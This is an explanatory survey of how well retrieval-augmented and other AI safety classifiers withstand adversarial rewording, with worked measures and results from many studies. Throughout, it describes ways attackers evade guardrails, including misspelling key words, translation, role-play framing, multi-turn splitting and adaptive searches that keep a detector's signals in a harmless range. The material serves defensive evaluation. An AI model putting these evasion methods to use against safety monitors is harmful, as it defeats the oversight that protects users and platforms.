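# Robustness of retrieval-augmented safety classifiers against adversarial inputs

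## What is a retrieval-augmented safety classifier, and what counts as robust?

A safety classifier is a program that labels a text as allowed or disallowed under a content policy. The text may be a question to a chatbot, the chatbot's reply or a post on a social network. A retrieval-augmented safety classifier first searches a stored collection of labelled examples, called the library, for the entries most similar to the new text, and uses them in its decision. Meta, Apple and the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu have published systems of this kind since 2024.

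People try to get harmful text past a classifier by misspelling it, paraphrasing it, translating it or putting it inside a story. A classifier is robust to the extent that it still flags harmful text after such changes while letting harmless text through. The second condition is necessary because a classifier that blocks everything would catch every altered version but be useless.

### From input to verdict

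*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey, sorts protective systems around large language models by where they act. Some inspect the user's prompt before it reaches the model, some inspect the model's internal activity while it works, and some inspect the reply before the user sees it. If any of these fails the check, the user gets a refusal. Many of these systems are guard models, which are language models trained or prompted to classify another model's inputs or outputs. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists several, including Llama Guard, from Meta, and WildGuard, which checks queries for malicious intent and replies for safety risks. On a social platform there may be no chatbot, and the classifier screens what users post.

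Most classifiers produce a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the operator sets the threshold at which a text counts as disallowed. The guard model in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses. Lowering a threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

A music app shows what retrieval adds. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, mentions a search for songs like "I Deserve to Bleed". A classifier could easily flag that search if it can't tell that the phrase is a song title. The paper also mentions users who got a music app to produce racist songs. Suppose the same app receives both the harmless search and a request for a racist song.

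An embedding model turns each request into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The retriever then compares that list with the stored lists for the library and returns the k closest entries, where k is small, such as 5 or 16. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. For the song search, the closest entries would ideally be earlier searches for songs with grim titles, labelled allowed. For the racist song, they would be earlier requests for hateful lyrics, labelled disallowed. The reader is a model that receives the request and the retrieved examples with their labels. It might score the search at 0.1 and the racist request at 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the app runs the search and refuses the other request.

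In symbols, let x be the input and E(x) the k retrieved examples with their labels. The classifier estimates

P(unsafe | x, E(x))

and flags x when this probability reaches the threshold. A classifier without retrieval estimates P(unsafe | x). When the search returns nothing similar enough, the system that Guo and colleagues describe falls back on that simpler form.

The input now appears twice in the expression. Rewording it can change the verdict directly, because the reader model receives different words, and indirectly, because the retriever returns different examples. An ordinary classifier lacks the indirect route, which can help either the defender or the attacker.

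### Three ways to use the library

The simplest design stores only known bad items and flags anything close enough to one of them. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, built a pure version from 13,811 English jailbreak prompts, that is, prompts written to get a chatbot past its safety rules. The score of an input is its highest cosine similarity to any stored prompt:

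s(x) = max over stored prompts c of sim(x, c)

They chose the threshold that caught the most attacks while wrongly flagging at most 1% of harmless prompts, and settled on a similarity of 0.66 for use across languages. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses similarity to the three closest stored attacks as the first of several checks. A prompt's highest similarity to any stored attack can't fall as the library grows, so at a fixed threshold, adding attacks can create new flags but never remove one. Alanova and colleagues measured this effect on English prompts, evidently at a much looser threshold than the one that limited false flags to 1%. Going from a quarter of the library to all of it raised the share of attacks caught from 94.8% to 98.1%, and the share of harmless prompts flagged from 63% to 80%.

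Neighbour voting stores allowed and disallowed examples alike and lets the closest ones settle the label. In the system of Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, from Xiaohongshu, the retriever fetches the 16 nearest of 40,000 labelled posts. Each post has its own similarity threshold and casts one vote if the new post is close enough. The label with the most votes wins, average similarity breaks ties, and a human moderator takes over if no stored post qualifies. A second example is kNNGuard, which Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, examines. It needs only 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples. It consults the 13 nearest and weights each vote by closeness:

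score = Σ(yᵢ / dᵢ) / Σ(1 / dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the distance to neighbour i, and yᵢ is 1 for a rejected example and 0 for an allowed one. For example, if the three neighbours are a rejected example at distance 0.2 and two allowed ones at 0.4 and 0.5, their weights are 5, 2.5 and 2, so the score is 5 / 9.5, or about 0.53. The rejected example narrowly outweighs the two allowed ones because it is closer, whereas an unweighted vote would have favoured allowing the input by two to one.

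In the remaining design, a language model reads the retrieved examples and decides the verdict itself. Meta's *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) works this way. So does the example-driven set-up in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), which retrieves the ten closest posts for each label when moderating posts from the social network Bluesky. *AgentTrust* (2026), which concerns the screening of AI agents' actions, explains why a language model should make the decision. Two actions can look almost identical but differ in intent, and a system that copied the stored verdict would treat them alike. A language model can use the earlier case as evidence and still decide differently. The defence in *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (2025) is a hybrid that passes on the five best matches if any match clears a similarity threshold, and otherwise classifies the input without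 examples.

### Why builders want a library

The main attraction of a retrieval-augmented classifier is that it can be repaired quickly. As Ronchetti points out, changing the policy of a fine-tuned guard model (one that developers have trained further on labelled safety data) means collecting new data and training it again. Chen and colleagues estimate that this takes several days to weeks, while editing the library takes minutes to hours.

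Lu and colleagues tested how well such edits work. They collected 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women, then revised the policy so that the correct label changed for 10,000 of them, without altering the posts. After its library was relabelled, their voting system's precision (roughly, the share of its labels that are right, defined more fully below) fell from 84.6% to 82.9%, averaged over four risk levels. A fine-tuned model fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. Their Class-RAG baseline, which also had an editable library, fell slightly further, from 79.5% to 66.0%. This suggests that an editable library does not guarantee an adaptable classifier when a trained model reads the examples and decides the label.

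A classifier that can be repaired quickly is not necessarily robust. An operator can add an example of an attack only after someone has noticed the attack. Whether the new example helps catch the next variant depends on whether the search still retrieves it when the attack is reworded.

### Kinds of rewording and kinds of test

Rewording here means any change to a text's surface form that keeps its harmful meaning. The lightest kind alters characters through typos, stray spaces or punctuation, or symbols that resemble letters. People can still read the result, but software that splits text into familiar pieces may produce quite different pieces. Word substitution replaces the words that reveal the harm and keeps the rest of the sentence. Paraphrase rewrites the whole sentence. Encoding and translation move the text into another script, cipher or language, and Wang and colleagues cite findings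 that safety training is often weaker in languages with little training data. Role-play framing keeps the request mostly intact and adds a fictional scene or an assigned character around it.

Added framing is a particular problem for retrieval because the retriever usually represents the whole text as one list of numbers for comparison. Ronchetti found that representing a long document this way dilutes a short unsafe passage inside it. Attackers can also combine these methods, or spread a request over several turns of conversation so that no single message looks bad. Spreading a request over turns is not rewording in the sense used here, but it defeats many of the same classifiers.

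How the attacker finds the new wording matters as much as its type. In a static test, researchers fix the altered inputs in advance. For example, Alanova and colleagues translated English prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic with two translation systems and did not edit the output. In an adaptive test, the attacker tailors inputs to a particular classifier, either by revising them after each response or by using knowledge of its design. Against a retrieval-augmented classifier, such an attacker can target both the retriever and the reader.

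Transfer attacks fall in between. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these attacks, which are developed on another system, from direct attacks, which the attacker develops on the target system itself. A prompt that someone refined over a hundred attempts against one chatbot is still a static test for a classifier that wasn't used in the refining.

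Static tests are easy to run and repeat, but they overstate robustness. An attacker who gets feedback can always fall back on the fixed list, so the worst case is at least as bad as the static result. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that filters in general reduce successful attacks on curated datasets but do less well against adaptive attackers.

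### The measures

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 messages, of which 50 are harmful and 950 harmless. It flags 40 of the harmful ones and 19 of the harmless ones.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged messages that are harmful | 40 of 59, or 68% |
| Recall | Share of harmful messages that the classifier flags | 40 of 50, or 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless messages that the classifier flags | 19 of 950, or 2% |

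Now the operator lowers the threshold, and the classifier flags 45 harmful and 95 harmless messages. Recall rises to 90%, the false positive rate rises to 10%, and precision drops to 32%. Because harmful messages are rare, even a modest false positive rate can mean that most flagged messages are harmless.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls from the highest score. If a classifier ranks five messages and places the two harmful ones first and third, precision is 1 at the first harmful message and 2/3 at the second. Their average, 0.83, is the usual estimate of the area. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking scores roughly the share of harmful items, 0.05 in the example above, so AUPRC figures from different datasets are hard to compare. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness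 from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), where 3.6% of the test items were harmful, a classifier that saw only the prompts scored 0.052, barely better than guessing. Some studies instead report AUROC, the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 regardless of the share of harmful items.

Both areas measure ranking and don't depend on the threshold in use, so they can hide a failure. If misspelling lowers every harmful score from 0.9 to 0.4 while the harmless scores stay at 0.1, the ranking is still perfect and AUPRC is still 1, but a system with a threshold of 0.5 would now let every harmful input through.

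Chouldechova and colleagues define attack success rate as the fraction of attacks judged successful, and nearly all the difficulty is in deciding what counts as success. Suppose an attacker rewords all 50 harmful messages from the earlier example. The ten that the classifier missed before still pass, and so do ten of the 40 that it caught. The success rate is 25% (10 of 40) if we count only the messages that the classifier used to catch, and 40% (20 of 50) if we count every message that gets past it. If the chatbot behind the classifier refuses 12 of those 20, it gives only eight harmful answers, and the rate based on those answers is 16% (8 of 50). Wang and colleagues call the share of messages that pass the check the pass guardrail rate, and reserve attack success rate for cases in which the model also produces the harmful output.

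The attack success rate can also be misleading if researchers compute it only over prompts that pass the filter. Alanova and colleagues warn that it can then rise while the number of successful attacks falls. For example, if 40 of 100 attacks succeed without a filter, the rate is 40%. If a filter removes 60 of those attacks, including 20 of the successful ones, 20 of the remaining 40 succeed. The rate rises to 50%, although the number of successful attacks has halved.

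When an attack's success depends on the model's reply, someone also has to judge whether the reply is harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 replies, 520 from each of two language models under one type of attack. The measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator and model, while a human annotator put the two models at 4.2% and 5.0%. One evaluator scored replies from 1 to 5, and its success rate fell from 4.6% when a score of 3 or more counted as success to 1.3% when only a 5 did. Differences of a few percentage points between studies therefore mean little unless the studies use the same definition of success, the same evaluator and an attacker with the same number of tries.

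### Two expectations

Optimists about retrieval assume that an embedding captures meaning more than wording. Alanova and colleagues hypothesize that malicious intent forms a connected region in embedding space. If so, a paraphrased threat would still fall among known threats, and the retriever would return the right examples even when the wording is new. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) lists detecting paraphrased attacks as one advantage of matching against a database of known attacks.

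The pessimistic view is that similarity is a poor guide to harm. Guo and colleagues describe a harmless remark about disliking the colour black that retrieves a racist remark about people, because the two share most of their words. The retrieved remark is a misleading example because it resembles the input but carries the wrong label for it. An attacker would want a harmful text to retrieve harmless neighbours. *Membrane* (2026), a safety memory for AI agents, adds a separate model call to check whether each retrieved entry is relevant, since some share only incidental overlap with the query.

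In a translation test by Alanova and colleagues, with false positives held to 1%, the main embedding model caught between 78.5% and 91.9% of attacks, depending on language, in a dataset where most attacks followed familiar templates. In a more varied dataset, it caught between 3.3% and 6.4%. The lowest rate was for the untranslated English prompts, so translation does not explain the drop. A more likely cause is that the library held nothing close to these attacks in any language, since a search can match a reworded attack to known ones only if the library contains similar examples.

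The effect of a bad search depends on the design. Similarity flagging misses a harmful text that is not close enough to any stored attack. The voting system of Lu and colleagues sends a text to a human if no stored post is close enough, but if the wrong posts are close enough, they decide the label. A language model that reads the retrieved examples also sees the input, so it can overrule poor examples unless its training has made it rely on them too much.

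## How well do safety classifiers without retrieval withstand rewording?

In early 2017 Google and its sister company Jigsaw launched Perspective, a service that scores how toxic a comment is. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, found that slight misspellings cut the scores of nine abusive phrases from 79–91% to 2–20%, and that harmless negations of the same phrases still scored 65% or more. Both errors suggest that the score depended more on particular words than on the sentence's meaning.

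*Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (2018) describes a partial fix, a clean-up step that restored the intended scores by returning disguised words to their usual spelling before Perspective scored them. This step can only help when the text contains a disguised offending word, so it has no effect on negation or paraphrase. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) still lists typos and negation as the service's two weaknesses, and reports that Perspective had not significantly improved since the 2017 findings.

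Other safety classifiers have changed more than Perspective has. Many are now guard models, and researchers test them with paraphrase, translation, fictional framing and requests spread over a conversation, as well as misspellings. They withstand some of these much better than others.

### Four commercial services

In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) tested four services that screen text for other companies: OpenAI's Moderation API, Perspective, Google Cloud's text moderation and Clarifai's. They checked whether each service treats comments about different groups of people alike, and whether its verdict stays the same when only the wording changes. They used a public collection of comments that mention gender, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation, plus 1,147 comments from openly left-leaning and right-leaning Reddit forums.

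Achara and Chhabra measured fairness by comparing the share of comments flagged for a majority group with the share flagged for minority groups, so a service that flags 30% of one and 20% of the other has a gap of 0.10. For OpenAI's service, the gap was 0.033 for disability, 0.051 for ethnicity, 0.074 for gender and 0.132 for sexual orientation. Sexual orientation produced the largest gaps in all four services. This measure ignores whether the comments about one group were more abusive, so a gap does not prove bias. They therefore repeated the comparison using only comments that a separate model had rated as negative towards the group, and OpenAI's service again had the largest gaps. Google's service had the smallest, but it also flagged far more comments than the others, and a service that flags most comments has little room to treat groups differently.

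To test consistency, they reworded the comments either by translating sentences into German and back or by having a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rewrite them without being told to evade detection. The table shows the change in the share of flagged comments, in percentage points, as a range over the five datasets.

| Service | Back-translation | Paraphrase by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.7–5.7 | 20.1–31.8 |
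| Perspective | 1.3–2.6 | 7.3–14.4 |
| Google Cloud | 2.8–6.4 | 8.8–17.4 |
| Clarifai | 1.7–2.9 | 5.4–12.8 |

These figures make the services look steadier than they are because they measure the net change in the share of comments flagged, so a comment that gains a flag cancels out one that loses a flag. The change also depends on how many comments a service flagged to begin with. If a service flags 20 of 100 comments and loses 12 of those flags after paraphrase, the share flagged falls by only 12 points, although the service now misses 60% of what it used to catch. On the Reddit comments, OpenAI's service still flagged only 35% of those it had flagged before paraphrase. Perspective and Clarifai also dropped most of their flags.

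Some flags were rightly lost, since a paraphrase can remove the offence. Achara and Chhabra read 300 paraphrases of harmful comments and judged that 19 of 200 from the public collection and 16 of 100 from Reddit had become harmless. That is too few to account for a loss of 65%. The results are dated, though, because they concern an older version of OpenAI's model. Achara and Chhabra also applied a threshold of 0.5 to the other three services, while Perspective's developers recommend 0.7 or higher. Even so, a model's ordinary paraphrases, which were not designed to evade detection, removed most of a service's flags.

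### Guard models and families of attack

People who attack a chatbot do try to fool the classifier. Wang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of guardrails under such attacks, with nine guardrails in thirteen configurations. Most screened the prompt, some screened the reply, and a few monitored the chatbot's internal activity. The chatbot in the main experiment was Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The nine attacks came from five families:

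- jailbreak prompts that people wrote and shared online
- prompts that a search algorithm optimised
- prompts that another language model generated
- implicit attacks, which hide the request by splitting it up or by putting it in another language, here Bengali
- multi-turn attacks, which spread the request over a conversation.

An attack counted as successful only if it got past the guardrail and the chatbot gave a reply that GPT-4o rated at the top score for harm. Without any guardrail, the nine attacks had an average success rate of 23.7%. The best guardrail, GuardReasoner, which reasons step by step before giving a verdict, lowered this to 13.5%. SmoothLLM, which makes random character changes to copies of the prompt and examines the replies, raised it to 30.3%. The increase came from a single multi-turn attack, whose success rate rose from 22.7% to 89.3%.

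The averages hide large differences between families. The next table shows the share of attacks that got past each of four of the guard models when they screened prompts, regardless of how the chatbot then responded.

| Guard model | Written by people | Split and disguised | Bengali | Multi-turn, fixed | Multi-turn, adaptive | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 56.3% | 84.0% | 95.2% | 96.7% | 100% | 70.4% |
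| Prompt Guard | 0.0% | 94.0% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 59.7% |
| WildGuard | 3.3% | 50.0% | 79.7% | 75.7% | 98.0% | 35.2% |
| GuardReasoner | 0.9% | 36.0% | 34.9% | 74.0% | 96.0% | 28.0% |

Three of the four classifiers almost always recognised jailbreak prompts that had circulated online, but all four did far worse when the request was split up or spread over a conversation. The chatbot's own training prevented harmful answers to many of the prompts the classifiers missed. For example, Llama Guard let through 95.2% of the Bengali prompts, but only 4.4% of them ended in a harmful answer. A platform that screens users' posts has no second safeguard like this, because it publishes any post that passes the classifier.

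*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) repeated six of the nine attacks on the same chatbot, and comparing the two studies shows how much the results depend on what is counted. When Llama Guard screened replies to human-written jailbreaks, both studies found that 6.1% of attacks succeeded. But the share that passed the guard was 6.1% in Wang and colleagues' study and 96.6% in *SelfGrader*. This is probably because Wang and colleagues counted only the harmful replies that got through, while *SelfGrader* counted every reply that did, including refusals that no guard should block. Other disagreements are harder to explain. For example, Prompt Guard passed 99.5% of the fixed multi-turn attacks in Wang and colleagues' study and none in *SelfGrader*. The broad pattern across families is therefore more reliable than any single figure in the table.

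### Newer guard models

The Llama Guard in that comparison is the original version, built on a 2023 language model. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compares fifteen more recent guard models on Russian requests, both clean and disguised. Most of the disguises changed the characters, using methods such as transliteration, inserted symbols and typing with the wrong keyboard layout, and some rewrote the request informally. The table shows five of the fifteen models.

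| Guard model | Harmful requests missed, clean → disguised | Harmless requests flagged, clean → disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 8% → 15% | 3% → 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 10% → 21% | 3% → 3% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 5% → 13% | 2% → 13% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol | 22% → 41% | 4% → 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 38% → 16% | 7% → 24% |

Twelve of the fifteen guards missed a larger share of harmful requests when the text was disguised, and the share roughly doubled for the better guards. The other three, the Llama Guard models, missed fewer harmful requests but also flagged more harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 seems to flag text because it is garbled, so it would look robust in a test that contained only attacks.

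Oblakov and colleagues trained their own model, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, on disguised examples of both harmful and harmless text, but its false positive rate still rose from 1.6% on clean requests to 26.2% on those typed with the wrong keyboard layout. They also built the Russian test set and used it during development, which favours their model. The requests in the clean and disguised sets do not match one to one, so the differences are approximate. Still, the better current guards no longer fail as badly under character changes as Perspective did in 2017, at least when the changes are fixed in advance.

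Rewording that keeps the spelling intact may be a smaller problem for large models. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) compares about twenty models that check the behaviour of AI agents, using paraphrases and translations that the researchers finalised before running any guard. Results hardly changed for large general-purpose models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.2, but changed considerably more for small specialised guards such as ShieldAgent and AgentDoG. Translation generally affected these small guards about twice as much as paraphrase did. Some small general-purpose models also held steady, so size does not fully explain the difference. The main check found 521 of 522 rewordings equivalent to the original. They test how well a guard handles natural variety in language, which is easier than withstanding an attacker.

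### Missing the harm and missing the disguise

A classifier can miss a harmful request because it doesn't recognise that kind of harm or because the request's form hides it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports examples of both from live traffic. The security company Sangfor deployed a guard model on 30 March 2026 and looked for threats that it missed between April and June. The researchers selected six. Three used unfamiliar forms: rewriting in classical Chinese, role-play and mathematical notation. The other three involved content that the guard's training had not covered: misinformation about territorial sovereignty, misinformation that could cause physical harm, and help with gambling. The even split reflects the researchers' selection, so it does not show which kind of failure is more common.

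The difference matters because some guardrails respond mainly to a prompt's form. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Prompt Guard, which Meta built to detect jailbreaks and injected instructions, caught all the jailbreak prompts that people had shared online but none of the Bengali prompts. A harmful question in plain Bengali need not contain any of the usual marks of a jailbreak. A filter that measures how improbable a text is as ordinary language had an even narrower range, stopping 38% of prompts with an optimised string of near-gibberish attached and none from the other eight attacks.

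Detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that a model reads, also miss more attacks when the wording is subtle. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested hand-written patterns on 8,276 attacks from three public benchmarks. The patterns caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of those that hid an instruction in a document without such wording.

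Guards that judge content have the opposite weakness, because they can miss a harmful request if they don't recognise its topic as harmful. Sangfor's guard needed better coverage of gambling as well as a separate fix for classical Chinese, and a longer list of jailbreak templates would not have helped with gambling. A single detection rate combines these two kinds of failure. What counts as a false alarm also depends on what the guard is meant to detect. A detector of jailbreak forms should flag a harmless question inside a well-known jailbreak template, but a detector of harmful content should not.

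### Why fixed tests flatter a classifier

Most of the figures so far come from static tests, which overstate robustness partly because the classifier may have been trained on the test prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The best model overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that the training data included public test prompts.

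That is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. The new prompts were also harder, since many presented a harmful request as academic research or company business. Nearly all of them were harmful (135 of 145), while almost half of the public ones were harmless, so a guard that tends to allow prompts would do worse on the new set even if it had never seen any of the prompts. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 points, but a model with a small gap can still be mediocre on both sets. Young also found that two of the guard models sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it, a failure that accuracy figures don't capture.

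Munirathinam reports a larger drop for one detector, which looks for sudden changes of writing style inside a document that may indicate an inserted instruction. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was a perfect 1.0 on a test set that Munirathinam had generated from templates, but 0 on 50 newly generated business documents, 30 of which contained paraphrased instructions.

The other reason is that a static test usually gives each attack one try. Suppose a classifier stops 95% of rewrites, so that each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n gets through is

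1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

At a 5% pass rate per try, an attacker who makes 20 tries succeeds about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Fourteen tries are enough for an even chance. Cutting the pass rate to 1% would lower the figure for 20 tries to about 18%. The classifier would then block all 20 tries about 82% of the time, compared with the 99% block rate measured in a single-try test.

Real tries are not independent, partly because some requests are easy to disguise and others are nearly impossible. This lowers the chance that at least one of several tries succeeds, for a given average pass rate. Suppose half of all requests can never pass and the other half pass 10% of the time. The average is still 5% per try, but 20 tries produce at least one success for only about 44% of requests. If 5% of requests always pass and the rest never do, further tries add nothing. Rewrites of the same request also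 tend to resemble one another, so a classifier that flags one will probably flag the next.

An attacker who sees which versions the classifier blocked can keep what worked and change the rest, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than the first. But an operator may suspend the account after several blocked attempts. A real attacker could therefore do better or worse than the 64%, which illustrates how quickly small risks add up.

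### When the attacker adapts to the classifier

The clearest measurements of adaptation come from researchers who tested existing defences while building their own. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined four detectors that read a chatbot's internal signals as it processes a prompt. They set each detector to flag 5% of a sample of harmless prompts. They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the chatbot and the detector, and used an algorithm to search for prompts that would draw out a harmful answer without being flagged. The table shows the share of attacks that each detector caught, including the researchers' own, MTK.

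| Detector | Ordinary attack | Adapted attack, Llama 2 | Adapted attack, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% |

The four older detectors missed most of the attacks. Each reduces the prompt to a fixed set of internal measurements and draws a boundary between harmless and harmful values. An attacker who knows the measurements can keep them within the harmless range and carry out the attack through features the detector doesn't measure. MTK instead records, at every layer of the model, how close the prompt is to known harmless prompts compared with known harmful ones. A harmless prompt's record seems to be harder to imitate. Attacks both evaded the detector and produced a harmful answer 17% of the time against MTK on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna, compared with averages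 of 60% and 88% against the other four detectors.

However, the same people designed MTK and the attack on it. Their search method was poorly suited to MTK's score, so they had to attack an approximation of the score, and someone else may find a better approximation. The attacker in this experiment also had complete access to the model's internals, which is realistic for models anyone can download but less so for a commercial service that returns only verdicts.

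Munirathinam found an equally sharp drop in a small test of a detector that compares a text with known attack phrases and allows for synonyms. The detector caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, but none once the attacker knew how it worked. Combining detectors helped. Attacks tailored to the style-change detector cut its detection rate from 100% to 0%, but the full set of detectors still caught all 20, or 14 when Munirathinam removed a trained classifier. The attacks weren't tailored to the full set, so the test shows that evading one detector doesn't necessarily mean evading the rest. An attacker who adapts to the whole combination might do better.

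Some adaptive attacks are weak. Wang and colleagues tested two that revised a single prompt in response to the results. WildGuard let through 6% of one and none of the other, and GuardReasoner let through 7% and 2%. Only the adaptive attack that ran over several turns had high pass rates against all thirteen configurations (71% or more). The conversation format may have contributed as much as the adaptation, because the fixed multi-turn attack also passed most guards that screened prompts. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried a search that adapted to the guard. It passed Llama Guard 47% of the time, while their ordinary attacks averaged 70%. It never passed their own guard, SelfGrader, but that is little evidence of robustness because the attack was weak.

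Adaptive rewriting has also worked against large general-purpose models acting as moderators. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reported that it got past the strongest moderator tested in 73% of cases while keeping the text readable. That figure fell to 40% when a second model did the rewriting and to 12% with a third, which mostly refused the task or toned the text down. The same moderator can therefore look weak or fairly strong depending on which model attacks it.

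### The price of strictness

A classifier can always catch more attacks by flagging more prompts, including harmless ones. In Young's study, the Llama Guard models allowed 97% to 99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones. QGuard, which asks a language model a series of yes-or-no safety questions, stopped every attack in tests by Zhang, Hu and colleagues but also blocked nearly 100% of harmless prompts.

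The paper's own guard, SelfGrader, offers a cleaner comparison because only its strictness changes. It has a language model grade each prompt from 0 to 100 twice, once for how malicious it is and once for how benign, and combines the two grades. With both grades, it let through 2.5% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.9% of harmless prompts. With only the malicious grade, it let through 1.2% of attacks but flagged 29.3% of harmless prompts. With only the benign grade, it flagged just 0.2% of harmless prompts but let through 48.5% of attacks.

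For a service that receives 10,000 prompts, including 100 attacks, switching from both grades to the stricter setting of the malicious grade alone would stop one or two more attacks but block about 2,700 more harmless prompts. Few operators would accept that, but a study that reported only results on attacks would rank the stricter setting higher.

False alarms mostly affect people whose harmless questions contain alarming words, such as a shopkeeper who asks about shoplifting methods to look out for. Wang and colleagues found that one version of SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to look for harmful parts of a prompt, flagged 22.1% of such questions. Using their own set-up, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that SelfDefend flagged 4% of ordinary harmless prompts and 55% of those with alarming words. HSF, one of the detectors that read internal signals, flagged 5% and 32%. Some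 detectors, including SaP and MTK, showed no such rise.

Adding harmless but alarming-sounding questions to the training examples reduced false positives on such questions, but the effect on attack detection varied. SelfDefend's false positive rate fell from 55% to 26%, and it still caught 99% of attacks. SaP's fell from 3% to 1%, but its detection rate dropped from 73% to 41%.

Adjusting the threshold cannot solve this problem once an attacker has adapted. Suppose an adapted attack scores 0.3 and a harmless question about baking a bomb-shaped cake scores 0.6. Any threshold low enough to stop the attack will also block the question. The operator would need a classifier that scores the attack higher than the question.

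## How does rewording change which examples are retrieved?

Some retrievers compare texts by their embeddings and others by the words they share. Rewording a request can change which examples either kind retrieves, even when a person would understand the request the same way.

### From altered letters to different neighbours

An embedding model first splits a text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a list of numbers, adjusts the lists to reflect the surrounding tokens, and combines them into one embedding for the whole text. A misspelling changes the tokens. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2022) gives a mild example, in which a stray "d" at the end of "robustness" adds a third token but leaves the original two, "robust" and "ness", intact. A typo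 in the middle of the word is more likely to produce unfamiliar fragments. The changed tokens shift the embedding, so the nearest library entries may differ from those the original text would have retrieved.

Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas found that typos harmed retrieval most when they occurred in important words or in words that were rare in the model's training data. In the question "Where was president Lincoln born?", for example, a typo in "Lincoln" obscures what the question is about, while a typo in "was" has little effect. Someone trying to get past a filter therefore has the most reason to alter important or rare words.

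BM25, the standard method of word-matching search, doesn't use embeddings. It scores each library entry by the words the entry shares with the input, with more points for rarer words. A misspelled "Lincoln" matches nothing, so the right entry loses most of its points. A synonym doesn't match either, and a translation usually shares little with an English library except names and numbers. Changing the word order has no effect on the scores. Wrapping a request in a fictional scene doesn't remove the points for the request's own words, but entries that share words with the scene gain points too.

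Embedding search can match synonyms and translations because training places texts with similar meanings close together. How well this works depends on how far a rewording moves the embedding and how far apart the library entries are.

### How far can an embedding move?

Suppose the original text lies at distance r₁ from library entry a and at a greater distance r₂ from entry b. Rewording moves the text's embedding by a distance δ. By the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), neither distance can change by more than δ:

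new distance to a ≤ r₁ + δ

new distance to b ≥ r₂ − δ

Entry a is certain to stay nearer if r₁ + δ is less than r₂ − δ, which gives the condition

δ < (r₂ − r₁) / 2

With distances of 0.60 and 0.80, the order survives any shift smaller than 0.10. For embeddings of length 1, the conversion to cosine similarity is

cosine similarity = 1 − distance² / 2

The two entries therefore have similarities of 0.82 and 0.68 to the original text. A shift of 0.10 corresponds to a similarity of 0.995 between the original and reworded text, so the guarantee covers only tiny changes.

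The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the order can stay the same under much larger shifts. The worst case occurs only if the text moves directly away from a and towards b, and a shift in another direction may barely affect the order. The size of shift needed to change the order also depends on the distance between the two entries. In the example, a leads b by 0.82 − 0.68 = 0.14 in cosine similarity, and a shift of length δ can reduce that lead by at most δ times the distance between a and b. If the two entries are 0.70 apart, a stays ahead for any shift smaller than 0.20, twice what the simpler condition guarantees.

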